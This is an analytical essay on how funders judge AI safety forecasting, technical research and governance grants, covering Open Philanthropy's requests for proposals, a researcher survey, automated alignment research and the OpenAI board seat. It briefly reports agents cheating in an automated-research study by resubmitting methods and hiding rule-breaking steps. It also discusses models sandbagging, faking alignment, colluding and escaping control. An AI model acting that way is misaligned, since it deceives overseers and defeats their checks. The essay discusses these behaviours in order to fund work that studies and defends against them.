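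The same worry came up in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. When the Swift Centre's representative mentioned advising leading AI companies, Abramovitch suspected that this did more harm than good. The representative, a former head of policy at the campaign group ControlAI, replied that anyone who objected to testing models for dangerous behaviour might reach that conclusion. Another commenter added that many technical safety projects also work with AI companies, so the objection isn't specific to forecasting.

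The risk of helping AI companies build better models varies by project. A forecast of how much screening DNA orders would reduce the danger from engineered viruses gives them little help. But a benchmark for long research projects is useful both to a safety team and to engineers trying to improve the score. Funders could ask whether regulators or AI developers would gain more from each project's results, and pay for private reports when publication would mainly help the developers.

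### What happens when AI systems can forecast?

FRI's ForecastBench tests how well AI systems forecast. Rosenberg says its results suggested that AI systems could match top human forecasters in about a year if the trend continued. Open Philanthropy made an early grant for this kind of work, giving FRI $100,000 to develop a forecasting benchmark for language models with Jacob Steinhardt's lab. The grant came through the request for proposals that FRI's tournament had helped prompt.

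Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. Officials could then ask the exact question they care about and give the system confidential documents they couldn't show a public forecasting site. Abramovitch draws the opposite conclusion, that donors can stop paying for forecasting and wait if AI systems will soon be able to do it themselves.

He is probably right about platforms whose main job is to collect quick guesses from people. Suppose a panel costs $6,000 per question and an AI system gives an equally good answer for $60. If the answer is worth $1,000 to a grantmaker, they should use the AI system but not the panel. Many questions that aren't worth asking today would become worthwhile, and no donor would need to support the panel.

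Funders still have to choose the right questions, however cheap the answers are, because a forecast that can't change a grant isn't worth even $60. In tests by Dai and colleagues, even the strongest models did barely better than choosing moments at random when picking events that would move a betting market.

ForecastBench can't show whether AI systems are good at forecasting an existential catastrophe either. Researchers can score an AI system on thousands of questions that resolve within months but, as with superforecasters, accuracy on those questions may not carry over to events decades away. AI systems could at least produce the huge numbers of conditional forecasts that people find tedious to make, which might help researchers learn why two groups disagree.

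Funders can't postpone some forecasting work until it becomes cheap. An AI system in 2028 could produce new forecasts for almost nothing, but it couldn't recover what LEAP's experts would have predicted in 2026, before they knew the outcomes.

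## What is technical safety research expected to achieve?

Funders of technical safety research hope that the researchers they pay will find methods or measurements that AI developers will adopt to make their systems safer. That would improve safety more directly than forecasts do, since a forecast can make AI safer only by changing what somebody decides.

AI control shows how far a grant can get along this chain. Its methods are meant to prevent an AI system from doing serious damage even if the system tries to escape human control. Redwood Research developed it with money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, among others. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and staff at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have endorsed the approach. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended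 more than $70 million over two years for Redwood to expand. The endorsements suggest that developers take the approach seriously, but they don't show how much any company relies on it or whether it would work against a much more capable system.

### Where the chain is weakest

Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of finding a method, developers have an 80% chance of adopting it, and an adopted method has a 10% chance of working on a dangerous system. The chance that all three steps succeed is 4%. Making adoption certain would raise this only to 5%, while doubling the chance that the method works to 20% would raise it to 8%. Funders therefore need to know which step is least likely to succeed, and this differs between interpretability, evaluations and theory.

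Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model, such as which patterns of internal activity go with which ideas. They struggle most to turn discoveries into tools that developers need. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) acknowledged that interpretability had found few practical uses and had rarely beaten black-box methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs. A company that can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's answers has little reason to pay for a detector inside it. One reason to fund the work anyway is that future models may give misleading answers that can be detected only from their internal activity.

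Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Developers already run them, so adoption is less of a problem. The main difficulty is inferring from a good result that the system is safe. Open Philanthropy wrote that a dangerous model might pass by sandbagging, which means hiding its dangerous abilities from testers, or by behaving well until people give it more power. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers can also have a reason to understate a model's abilities, because a model that looks weaker may meet regulatory standards more easily. One respondent to their survey thought researchers could probably detect abilities they already suspected, but would find unexpected ones much harder to spot.

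Researchers working on the basic theory of alignment want to understand AI systems well enough to predict their behaviour in new situations, much as engineers use physics to predict how a new rocket will fly. The main doubt is whether they will find something useful in time. Open Philanthropy warned that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to produce practical methods. It thought the work might still matter if AI took many years to become dangerously superhuman, if society slowed development down, or if AI assistants sped up the research.

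### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 request for proposals, and had much more available if it received enough good applications. Applicants started with a 300-word summary. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation. The request covered 21 research areas in five groups. Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites and set a high bar for three others.

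| Group | Areas | Starred | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether standard safety training removes it |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Find out when a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Use a model's internal activity to catch harmful actions |
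| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimate the chance of failures too rare to show up in testing |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Invent a new way to align systems far beyond human ability |

Ordinary testing may not be enough to catch rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations. A tester who runs 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, but a company whose customers start 100 million conversations a day should expect about ten cases daily. Open Philanthropy wanted methods that would use the model's internal structure to estimate the probability of such failures.

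The funder wanted to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control, and also to find methods that would still work on far more capable systems. It suspected that many methods would work only on the weaker systems, because stronger ones might collude unnoticed or recognise when they were being tested. Yet it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to superintelligence. That bar is defensible, even though it seems inconsistent with the funder's doubts, because grantmakers may need years to tell a good theoretical proposal from a bad one.

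Open Philanthropy said that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well, that its priorities would probably change, and that the request was partly an experiment to see how many researchers wanted funding. It also called the danger speculative, with plausible but inconclusive reasons to expect AI systems to develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals.

No public list of the resulting grants seems to exist, so outsiders can't check whether the money went to the starred areas. Coefficient Giving later publicised work on sandbagging by Rui Zhang at Penn State University, which fits one of the 21 areas, but did not say whether the request had funded it. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a listing for trainee grantmakers. If the team spent the planned $40 million, the request accounted for about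 a quarter of that total.

### Benchmarks, and founders for unowned problems

Open Philanthropy had already run a narrower request for proposals on benchmarks for AI agents, which the 2022 forecasting tournament helped prompt. It gave $25 million through that request, according to O'Brien and colleagues, which was more than half of what it planned to spend on all 21 areas in 2025. Another request, on improving capability evaluations, also covered research into whether existing measurements can predict new abilities.

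By 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for people as well as proposals. *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders to tackle problems that no one has taken on, points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI has only begun to build such institutions. The Tailwind team thinks the main shortage is of talented people, so it pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

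Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three levels of funding:

| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and build a team |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months to launch and grow an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | A new organisation with an outstanding team, or the growth of one with a strong record |

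This is a marked change from the 2025 request, which set a higher bar for new organisations than for other applicants. Founders must have a convincing theory of change, but Coefficient Giving warns that they will get little feedback on whether it is working, in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists ideas that individual grantmakers have endorsed, and founders can also propose their own.

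*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) lists security software for AI companies and work on model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, among the gaps in AI safety work. A founder who starts an organisation to fill one of these gaps has to hire people and build a working institution before the research starts.

### A survey of research priorities

Coefficient Giving's lists reflect what its own grantmakers know. O'Brien and colleagues tried to get a broader view by surveying researchers for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in the areas under study, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

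The survey covered 105 research areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated each area from 1 to 5, according to how strongly they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance.** Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability.** An additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

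O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76. These came top and bottom:

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
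| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why models with a vast number of adjustable values can still learn general rules | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| 75 | Why training algorithms favour some solutions over others | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 |
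| 76 | How training searches through possible solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

The ranking partly agrees with Open Philanthropy's stars. Both give priority to work on deception, and to applying interpretability methods over finding more features inside models. In the ranking, validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th, while feature and circuit analysis came 60th. But defending against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) came only 51st, even though Open Philanthropy starred a related area.

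Several kinds of security work scored high on importance but low on tractability. Controlling access to a model's internal values, for example, scored 4.75 and 2.75. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such problems need larger, multi-year projects, which Tailwind's seed and scale grants could fund.

The scores are a poor basis for setting budgets. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 2, it would have fallen to joint eighth. Every area in the fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy categories dropped out for lack of answers, so their absence doesn't show that respondents thought them unimportant. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people had favoured their own fields. They find it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, but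 researchers rating subjects they work on would probably do that anyway.

The survey's definitions also affect the rankings. An accident that kills 100 people is very different from human extinction, and a funder worried mainly about extinction might rank the areas differently. The limit of two years and $10 million puts basic theory at a disadvantage. A promise score of 20 rather than 10 doesn't mean that a dollar does twice as much good, because the ratings measure agreement with a statement rather than benefit. The survey is more useful for finding areas that a funder's staff have overlooked.

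### Would developers do the work anyway?

AI companies already employ safety researchers and test their models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a grant pays for a test that a company would have built two years later. The grant then helps only if somebody needs the test during those two years. If the chance of that is 25%, the funder should count only a quarter of the benefit it would otherwise expect.

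This objection is strongest for faults that annoy customers, such as a chatbot's tendency to invent facts, because a company that fixes them can sell more. It is weaker for tests that might delay a product or force a company to meet stricter rules, and for methods that mainly benefit competitors and the public. Outsiders can also check a company's claims independently, which its own employees can't do.

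AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a coalition with £27 million for the work, so a philanthropist has to ask whether AISI would have funded a project, as well as whether a company would have done it. More money can still help if good projects remain unfunded. Of the 31 survey respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous abilities, five said the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent.

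### Could the results make AI more capable?

Technical safety research, like forecasting and measurement, can help developers build stronger models. One respondent to a survey by O'Brien and colleagues feared that research in the top-ranked area would do this, and wanted funders to support academic and independent researchers who need access to the latest models.

Some items on Open Philanthropy's list have the same problem. The list included research on small models that do more of their reasoning in written language, where people can read it. That could make models easier to supervise, but a better way of training models to reason at length could also make them more capable.

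A grant can speed up AI and still reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a grant cuts that risk by 1% of its current level but brings dangerous AI forward by a month, and each lost month of preparation raises the risk by 0.3%. The grant still lowers the risk by about 0.7%. If it brought dangerous AI forward by four months, it would raise the risk by about 0.2%. Nobody can measure these effects precisely, but funders can usually tell that a method for catching deception is less useful for building stronger models than a method for improving reasoning.

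Tools for monitoring AI agents could also help a government watch its citizens, so some respondents wanted funders to favour monitoring that governments don't directly control.

### Will AI systems soon do the research?

If AI systems can soon do safety research cheaply, a funder might do better to buy computing power than to train people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), which they wrote for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten common faults in small AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

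Other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents then worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. For each benchmark, the score was

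(result after training − result before) ÷ (perfect result − result before)

A model that rises from 40% to 85%, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one of them showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic also used the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. This test covered only the same ten faults.

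Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults the researchers tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But only the agents could learn from their scores and try again. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents' winning result looks better than it really is because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs and the human proposals an average of 20%, but Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

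The difference in cost is much clearer. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that train the small models, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work.

People may still account for most of the cost of a project. Suppose researchers need 200 hours to build good benchmarks for a new fault and check the agents' work. At $150 an hour, their time costs $30,000. With the cost of the agents included, $1 million would pay for about 32 such projects. Making the agents free would raise that to 33, while halving the researchers' hours would raise it to about 63. In this example, the funder should look for ways to save researchers' time before it buys more computing power.

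The agents also depended on earlier human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique, in which a model trains on its own honest answers. But starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, so people may add little by directing this kind of search. If so, researchers could spend more time on problems without good benchmarks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues make a similar case for automation in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, arguing that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

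Chen and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that people find hard to judge, such as working out what a model knows but doesn't say, where an agent's mistakes could easily go unnoticed. Even with clear benchmarks and a monitor, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

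The study therefore favours paying for computing power when a fault is easy to measure, particularly for independent groups that can't afford it. AI companies have their own chips and commercial reasons to fix many of these faults, so a grant to do the same work may add little. The case for paying people is stronger for research on theory and hidden misbehaviour, because a funder who bought thousands of hours of automated research could end up with more results than anyone knew how to check. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Open Philanthropy had already argued in 2025 that research done now could make early AI assistants more reliable and help prepare for automating the remaining research.

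## What is governance work expected to achieve?

An AI developer can ignore a good safety method if using it would cost money or delay a product. Governance funders hope to bring about laws, standards and company policies that make developers act more safely.

### From a grant to a law

Foundations have helped do this before with another dangerous technology. Muehlhauser, who was then leading Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, describes the case in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear sites. Many experts feared that terrorists or hostile states would obtain some of the weapons.

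1. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of the weapons.
2. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on who would control the arsenal as the country fell apart.
3. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.
4. The senators introduced a bill later that year, which they had drafted with Carter and others, and Congress passed it.
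5. The new programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states dismantle weapons. By 2013 it had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads.

Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But by Carter's own account, Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. If, for example, the report raised the chance of Congress passing such a law from 50% to 70%, the foundations could claim a fifth of the programme's benefit, which would still be a very large return on the cost of a report.

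Muehlhauser used the example only to show how much governance can achieve, and AI is a harder case. Inspectors can count warheads, and hardly anybody doubted that fewer loose ones would be better. A law that requires AI companies to publish safety plans might change what they write without changing which models they release. Some rules also don't last. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor cancelled it.

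### Why research and training came first

In 2020, Open Philanthropy had no fixed list of policies it wanted governments to adopt. Muehlhauser explained that it was hard to find "intermediate goals", meaning ones that would clearly improve the outcome if achieved. Stricter rules in America and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by making everybody richer, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

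He called this "sign uncertainty", because the funder doesn't know whether success would be good or bad. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so the expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the grant also has a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, leaving a 30% chance of doing nothing, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit, and the grant may no longer meet the funder's threshold.

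Under the same assumptions, a funder might pay for research first. If it could learn in advance whether the grant would do harm, it would make the grant only when it would not, and the expected benefit would return to 40 units. That knowledge is worth 30 units, three times the expected benefit of making the grant without it. Even a study with a one in ten chance of settling the question would be worth 3 units.

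Muehlhauser described four types of work that Open Philanthropy funded as a result:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for example at GovAI, a research group then based in Oxford
- research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems are reliable
- scholarships, career advice and other help for people entering the field
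- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

Trained people remain useful when the funder changes its mind about policy. In a personal essay a few months later, Muehlhauser imagined a "crunch time" of up to 20 years in which governments and companies would make the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that if it came this century, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. He advised people to build experience and credibility beforehand, so they could help once it was clearer what to do.

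The research had less success. Muehlhauser spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement on which would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, although several people, including him, had tried to create more clarity. One reader was surprised to hear of these attempts, because he had hardly seen anyone take basic steps such as listing plausible goals or working through near-term scenarios.

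### Asking the experts which goals to pursue

Open Philanthropy then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. The researchers sent their questions to 229 people they believed knowledgeable about the subject, according to Rethink Priorities' *Publications*. They hoped the answers would help people consider more goals and decide how much to focus on each goal and each "theory of victory", a broad account of how humanity might safely get through the arrival of advanced AI.

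Rethink Priorities offered a summary of the survey results to people who requested it and followed the rules on sharing. This restriction may have encouraged frank answers about sensitive policies, but it also makes it hard for the public to check how much respondents disagreed.

For a funder, the disagreement matters more than the average. Suppose ten experts rate two goals from −2 (very harmful) to 2 (very helpful). All ten give the first goal a 0. Five give the second goal a 2 and the other five give it a −2. Both goals average 0. The funder can ignore the first, but the second might be well worth pursuing if somebody could find out which five experts are right. A survey can't show that, and one critic thought funders would learn more if somebody reasoned carefully backwards from the desired outcome to the steps that would bring it about.

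### The request that closed in January 2026

By 2026, the funder was paying for a wide range of policy work without waiting for the experts to agree. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to individuals and organisations anywhere in the world until 25 January 2026. It covered these subjects:

- **Technical AI governance**, which includes tools for enforcing rules, such as ways to check how somebody is using AI chips.
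- **Policy**, where applicants might turn a general idea into something a government or company could adopt.
- **Law**, including questions such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm.
- **International coordination**, such as agreements between countries and ways to check that they keep them.
- **Strategic analysis**, which continues the search for goals worth pursuing.

Grants would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could pay for research, training or an organisation's general costs. Applicants began with a form that should take less than an hour, and could usually expect an answer within three weeks. Open Philanthropy had earlier published six considerations for judging governance proposals: the theory of change, the applicant's record, their strategic judgement, their awareness of risks, the cost-effectiveness of the budget and the size of the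 project.

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving's AI staff also listed projects they wanted founders to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies' conduct, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. These projects partly avoid the problem of not knowing whether a policy will help or harm, because a government can use an auditor or a checking tool under many laws, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But if no government or company ever makes a rule worth checking, the tool will achieve little.

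### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy made its largest early attempt to influence an AI company through a grant rather than legislation. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership in response.

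Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, careful analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about AI, get to know leading researchers and make safety work more respectable. It thought its grants would matter most if transformative AI came sooner than expected, within 20 years. In that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

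Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Some people objected immediately. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI didn't much need the money and benefited mainly from the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk.

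By early 2018, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of its four directors, with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. He left the board in 2021, the year Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. Karnofsky later acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse by speeding up AI and adding to the hype. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

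An anonymous commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had gone back through messages from the time, thought people were mistaken to believe that the grant had helped bring OpenAI into existence. The commenter described Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". The commenter also said that Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

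If OpenAI would have done just as well without the $30 million, then the money itself did little harm but also gave the funder little leverage. Hoffman's objection would then be stronger, because the endorsement would have been the main thing OpenAI received.

OpenAI went on to help start an AI race, but that alone doesn't make the grant a mistake, since a good decision can turn out badly. Two of the funder's predictions look better now than they did in 2017. Many experts now expect transformative AI within 20 years of the grant, and OpenAI did become extraordinarily important. The funder's weak assumption was that one director could change how such a company behaved, and there is little public evidence either way. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but it doesn't seem to have published an answer.

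Even without hindsight, Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant can be criticized for discussing the possible benefits at length but not the possibility that general funding and an endorsement would speed up AI development. Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Its staff may have discussed this possibility privately, since they said it would be too difficult to communicate all their reasoning. Three years later, Muehlhauser gave faster AI progress as an example of something that might be good or bad.

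### Too many researchers?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started work in 2023 to persuade the US Congress to pass strict AI safety laws. Its model bill would have made companies pay for independent audits of their most advanced AI systems, and let a new government office block a release if an audit was inadequate. By mid-2025 CAIP had run out of money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued in a series of posts that funders were paying for too many researchers and too few advocates. He had an obvious interest, because the funders he criticised had turned CAIP down and its staff were losing their jobs.

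Green-Lowe used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on American AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He left out his own staff of ten because he thought they would all very likely need jobs in other fields soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He classified people quickly and didn't publish their names, but he was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4.

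He thought the ratio should be reversed, because researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective and so are worth less when there are few advocates to help. He listed eleven policies that researchers had already proposed but that nobody had turned into detailed bills or promoted in Congress, and argued that a twelfth would only add to the backlog.

He also counted the staff who worked on AI safety grants at five funders. Giving partial credit for partial experience, he found the equivalent of 19 people with a background in research and 5 with one in political advocacy. He suspected that the funders preferred research because they understood it better. This is plausible, but the count doesn't establish it, because a funder with good reasons to prefer research would also hire researchers. Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert that April, and Longview was looking for a specialist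 in AI policy.

*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a later account by a former staff member, agrees that advocacy needs more money but is more critical of the centre. People familiar with the funders told the writer that the centre's own failings were the main reason it couldn't raise money. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early.

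The same account estimates that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a best guess of about $20 million a year, assuming total spending of $800 million. If the total was closer to the $566 million in Manifund's figures for 2025, the same share would be about $14 million. The true share could be from 1% to 15%, because donors often don't publish political grants. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was not opposed to all such work.

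American tax law explains part of the gap. Groups that spend heavily on lobbying usually have to register as 501(c)(4)s, so donors can't deduct their gifts, and foundations can find it harder to fund them. When Open Philanthropy rejected the centre's application, it wrote that these limits made money for such groups scarce and its bar for funding them especially high. It praised the centre's policy ideas but doubted its political skills.

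Funders also worry that advocacy can backfire. A clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a cause only one party supports, or lead to a bad law that lasts for decades, since Congress seldom repeals laws. By contrast, a bad research paper usually just wastes money. The former staff member agreed that this justified holding advocacy to a higher standard, but pointed out that AI was becoming a political issue anyway. If transformative AI might arrive within five years, a funder that keeps waiting for better research may lose its chance to influence the law.

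*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) repeats the 3.6 ratio and adds that in 2023 companies met with the European Commission about AI seven times as often as civil society groups did. It argues that funders treat repetition as waste, although people often have to hear an argument many times before they accept it.

A funder cannot tell from either ratio where the next dollar would do the most good. Some of the people Green-Lowe counted as researchers also brief officials, and one well-connected advocate may achieve more than ten newcomers. The main disagreement is about whether anyone yet knows which laws would help. Green-Lowe was confident that mandatory audits would, and if he is right, the case for hiring more people to promote them is strong. If Muehlhauser's 2021 doubts still hold, more advocates could just as easily help pass a harmful law. The case for advocacy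 is therefore strongest for modest measures that are easy to reverse, such as audits or protection for whistleblowers, and weaker for laws that would make the industry's structure hard to change.

### Should funders score applications?

Green-Lowe's other complaint was that AI safety funders don't evaluate applications the way many foundations and public bodies do. He had spent five years running funding rounds for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. For example, a housing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever the organisers couldn't measure, and everybody could see the results.

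By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave reasons but no scores when it rejected the centre, and Longview said only that it had found more promising opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to 5, but its managers had no shared list of what earned points. Green-Lowe estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend $600,000 a year on designing and explaining scoring rules, which would be about half a per cent of its AI governance budget.

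One grantmaker objected that groups would try to earn points instead of doing useful work. If a funder awarded points for meetings with congressional staff, applicants might arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could override the total score as long as they explained why.

The centre's own record shows how difficult this would be. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran 20 events and appeared in 46 news reports, which would probably have earned it a good score. Yet the former staff member said of its impact, "we don't really know". Scoring works well for housing because a family with a flat is clearly better off, but a meeting in Congress may lead to nothing.

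Written criteria would still help applicants find out what a funder wanted before they hired anyone. The criteria might also help the funder notice if it was holding advocates to a stricter standard than researchers. Coefficient Giving warned applicants to its 2026 request that it would give limited feedback because so many people apply.

Funders' secrecy about why they refuse grants also affects other donors. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public for money, one commenter advised caution because the large funders had all declined and might know something bad about the centre that they couldn't say publicly. Another reader thought it over overnight and gave $10,000. Small donors could make better decisions if funders explained their refusals, but an honest public explanation might ruin an organisation that somebody else would have been right to support.

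### Who gets the credit for a law?

The National Defense Authorization Act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, so many groups try to add something to it. CAIP, which had received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, tried to add to the act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025. Several congressional offices invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the defence bill and for general spending bills, and it sent them fifteen proposals.

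The centre closed months before the act passed, and neither Green-Lowe nor his former colleague named a provision that came from one of the fifteen. On this evidence, the funder can claim that its money helped the centre get a hearing, but not that it changed the law. To claim more, it would need to find a provision that matched a proposal, learn from the congressional office where the wording came from, and judge whether another group would have suggested it anyway. If the provision had a 30% chance of becoming law without the centre and a 40% chance with it, the centre would deserve credit for the increase of ten percentage points.

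The centre's best evidence is that three congressional offices accepted its changes to their drafts of earlier bills. The changes would, for example, have given a safety office more power and protected its officials' funding, but none of the three bills passed. Someone could compare the wording before and after the changes, but the custom in Washington is to keep such help confidential, so the centre couldn't name the offices.

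Even perfect records wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a law worth 90 units needs a researcher to develop the idea, a lawyer to draft the bill and an advocate to win votes, and a different funder pays for each. Each funder can truthfully say that its grant made a difference of 90 units, so together they claim 270. The opposite can also happen. If two advocacy groups were each strong enough to get the law passed alone, neither made a difference by itself, although together they were essential. Funders who compare research with advocacy by adding up such claims can easily get the wrong answer.

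Funders can more easily tell whether a grant created an organisation. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) says that funders such as Coefficient Giving, where Hazell works, have a strong record of starting effective organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Funders can partly check this by asking founders what they would have done without the money. But as with MATS, starting a good organisation is only an early step.

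### When one donor pays for many voices

Politicians judge advice partly by who gives it. If four think tanks support the same bill, a senator's adviser may count them as four independent opinions. An adviser who then learns that one couple funds all four may treat them as little more than one opinion, even if the experts reached their views separately. Opponents of the bill have a reason to point out the shared funding.

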